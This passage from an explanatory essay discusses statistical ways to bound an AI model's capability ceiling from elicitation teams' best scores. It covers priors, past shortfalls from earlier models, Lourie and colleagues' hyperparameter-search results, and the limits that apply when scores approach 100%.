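Suppose a company thinks there is a 50% chance that no team would cross the threshold and a 50% chance that one team in ten would. If ten teams all stay below it, the chance that the model is dangerous falls from 50% to 26%. With five teams it falls to 37%. But if the company's second possibility were that one team in a hundred would cross, ten failures would lower the chance only from 50% to 47%. This difference comes entirely from the company's prior about how rare a successful team would be, since the ten scores are the same.

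McCrea and colleagues advise checking how much the conclusion changes under different priors. They report that two plausible models of sightings led to different conclusions about whether the ivory-billed woodpecker is extinct, and that the answer also depended on the prior for the sighting rate.

A prior on α alone would not be enough to locate the ceiling. Even if α were known from earlier evaluations to be exactly 1, the 95% limit for the five invented scores would still be 138. An evaluator also needs to know how wide the range of scores is, or how large past shortfalls have been.

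Evaluators can use past shortfalls without assuming anything about the shape of F. Suppose they know how far the best of five teams fell short on each of ten earlier models, and the new model is comparable to them. Each of the eleven shortfalls is then equally likely to be the largest, so there is a 91% chance that the new model's shortfall is no larger than the largest of the earlier ten. With 19 earlier models, the chance is 95%.

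This approach needs a long series of similar contests. It also needs the old models' ceilings, but later work on an old model gives only a lower bound on its ceiling. And the new model has to be comparable to the old ones, which is doubtful if it has abilities they lacked or if new elicitation techniques have appeared.

The closest evidence that α itself carries over between models comes from the hyperparameter searches, where models tuned over the same ranges had the same effective number of hyperparameters. Lourie and colleagues suggest that this number depends more on which settings are tuned than on the model. If elicitation is similar, evaluators could estimate α from an old model and use it for a new one. But the follow-up study found that the effective number fell as language models grew, so a value from a much smaller model may not hold for a larger one.

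### What 48 draws can do

We can sometimes work out the shape of the tail if we know enough about how scores arise. Lourie and colleagues could do this for hyperparameters because the score falls off quadratically near the best combination, and random variation between runs adds normally distributed noise.

They tested how useful this knowledge was by using only 48 of the training runs for each of their three main models. From each set of 48, they estimated how the best result would improve as the search continued, with 80% confidence bands. They then compared these estimates with the results from all 1,024 runs.

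Bands computed without assuming a shape for the curve became uninformative after eight runs. Bands computed by assuming the quadratic shape extended past all 48 runs, and they contained the true curve whenever the other bands did. But the confidence level was only 80%, and Lourie and colleagues note that with three models, there is a 49% chance that at least one band misses the true curve.

Ten teams provide about a fifth as many draws as 48 runs do, and three teams provide a sixteenth. The shape has four unknowns: the best attainable score, the spread, the effective number of hyperparameters and the amount of noise. It held for roughly a third to a little over half of the 48 runs, or about 16 to 27. If the same proportions applied, an evaluator with ten teams would have only three to six scores from which to estimate the four unknowns.

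The estimate also depends on set-ups being chosen in the way the method assumes. Lourie and colleagues drew combinations at random from ranges they had chosen, and they warn that the ranges must contain the best combination. Elicitation teams don't choose their set-ups this way, and nobody can list everything they might try. If a 40-point gain depends on a technique that none of them has found, their scores might fit the quadratic shape perfectly and still give a precise estimate of the ceiling that is far too low.

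### When the best score is close to 100%

The ceiling cannot exceed the scale limit of 100%, so it is at most 38 points above a best score of 62% and at most 4 points above a best score of 96%. This holds for any F and any number of teams, even if the teams all copied each other. The scale limit also applies to the model ceiling.

This approach works only if the successes are real and the test is large enough that luck can't account for much of the 96%. When both conditions hold, it is the only one of the three that can locate the ceiling with as few as three teams.

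But it works only for a model that has passed nearly the whole test. If the danger threshold is 80%, a model that scores 96% has already crossed it, and the company can make its decision without knowing the ceiling.

A high score on an easy test is also weak evidence of how well a model can do on harder tasks. Suppose the best team solves 48 of 50 tasks, then the evaluator adds 50 harder ones and the team solves 10 of them. Its score drops from 96% to 58%, and the largest possible shortfall grows from 4 points to 42. The longer test gives a better picture of what the model can do, but the 100% maximum no longer shows how close the team came to the ceiling.
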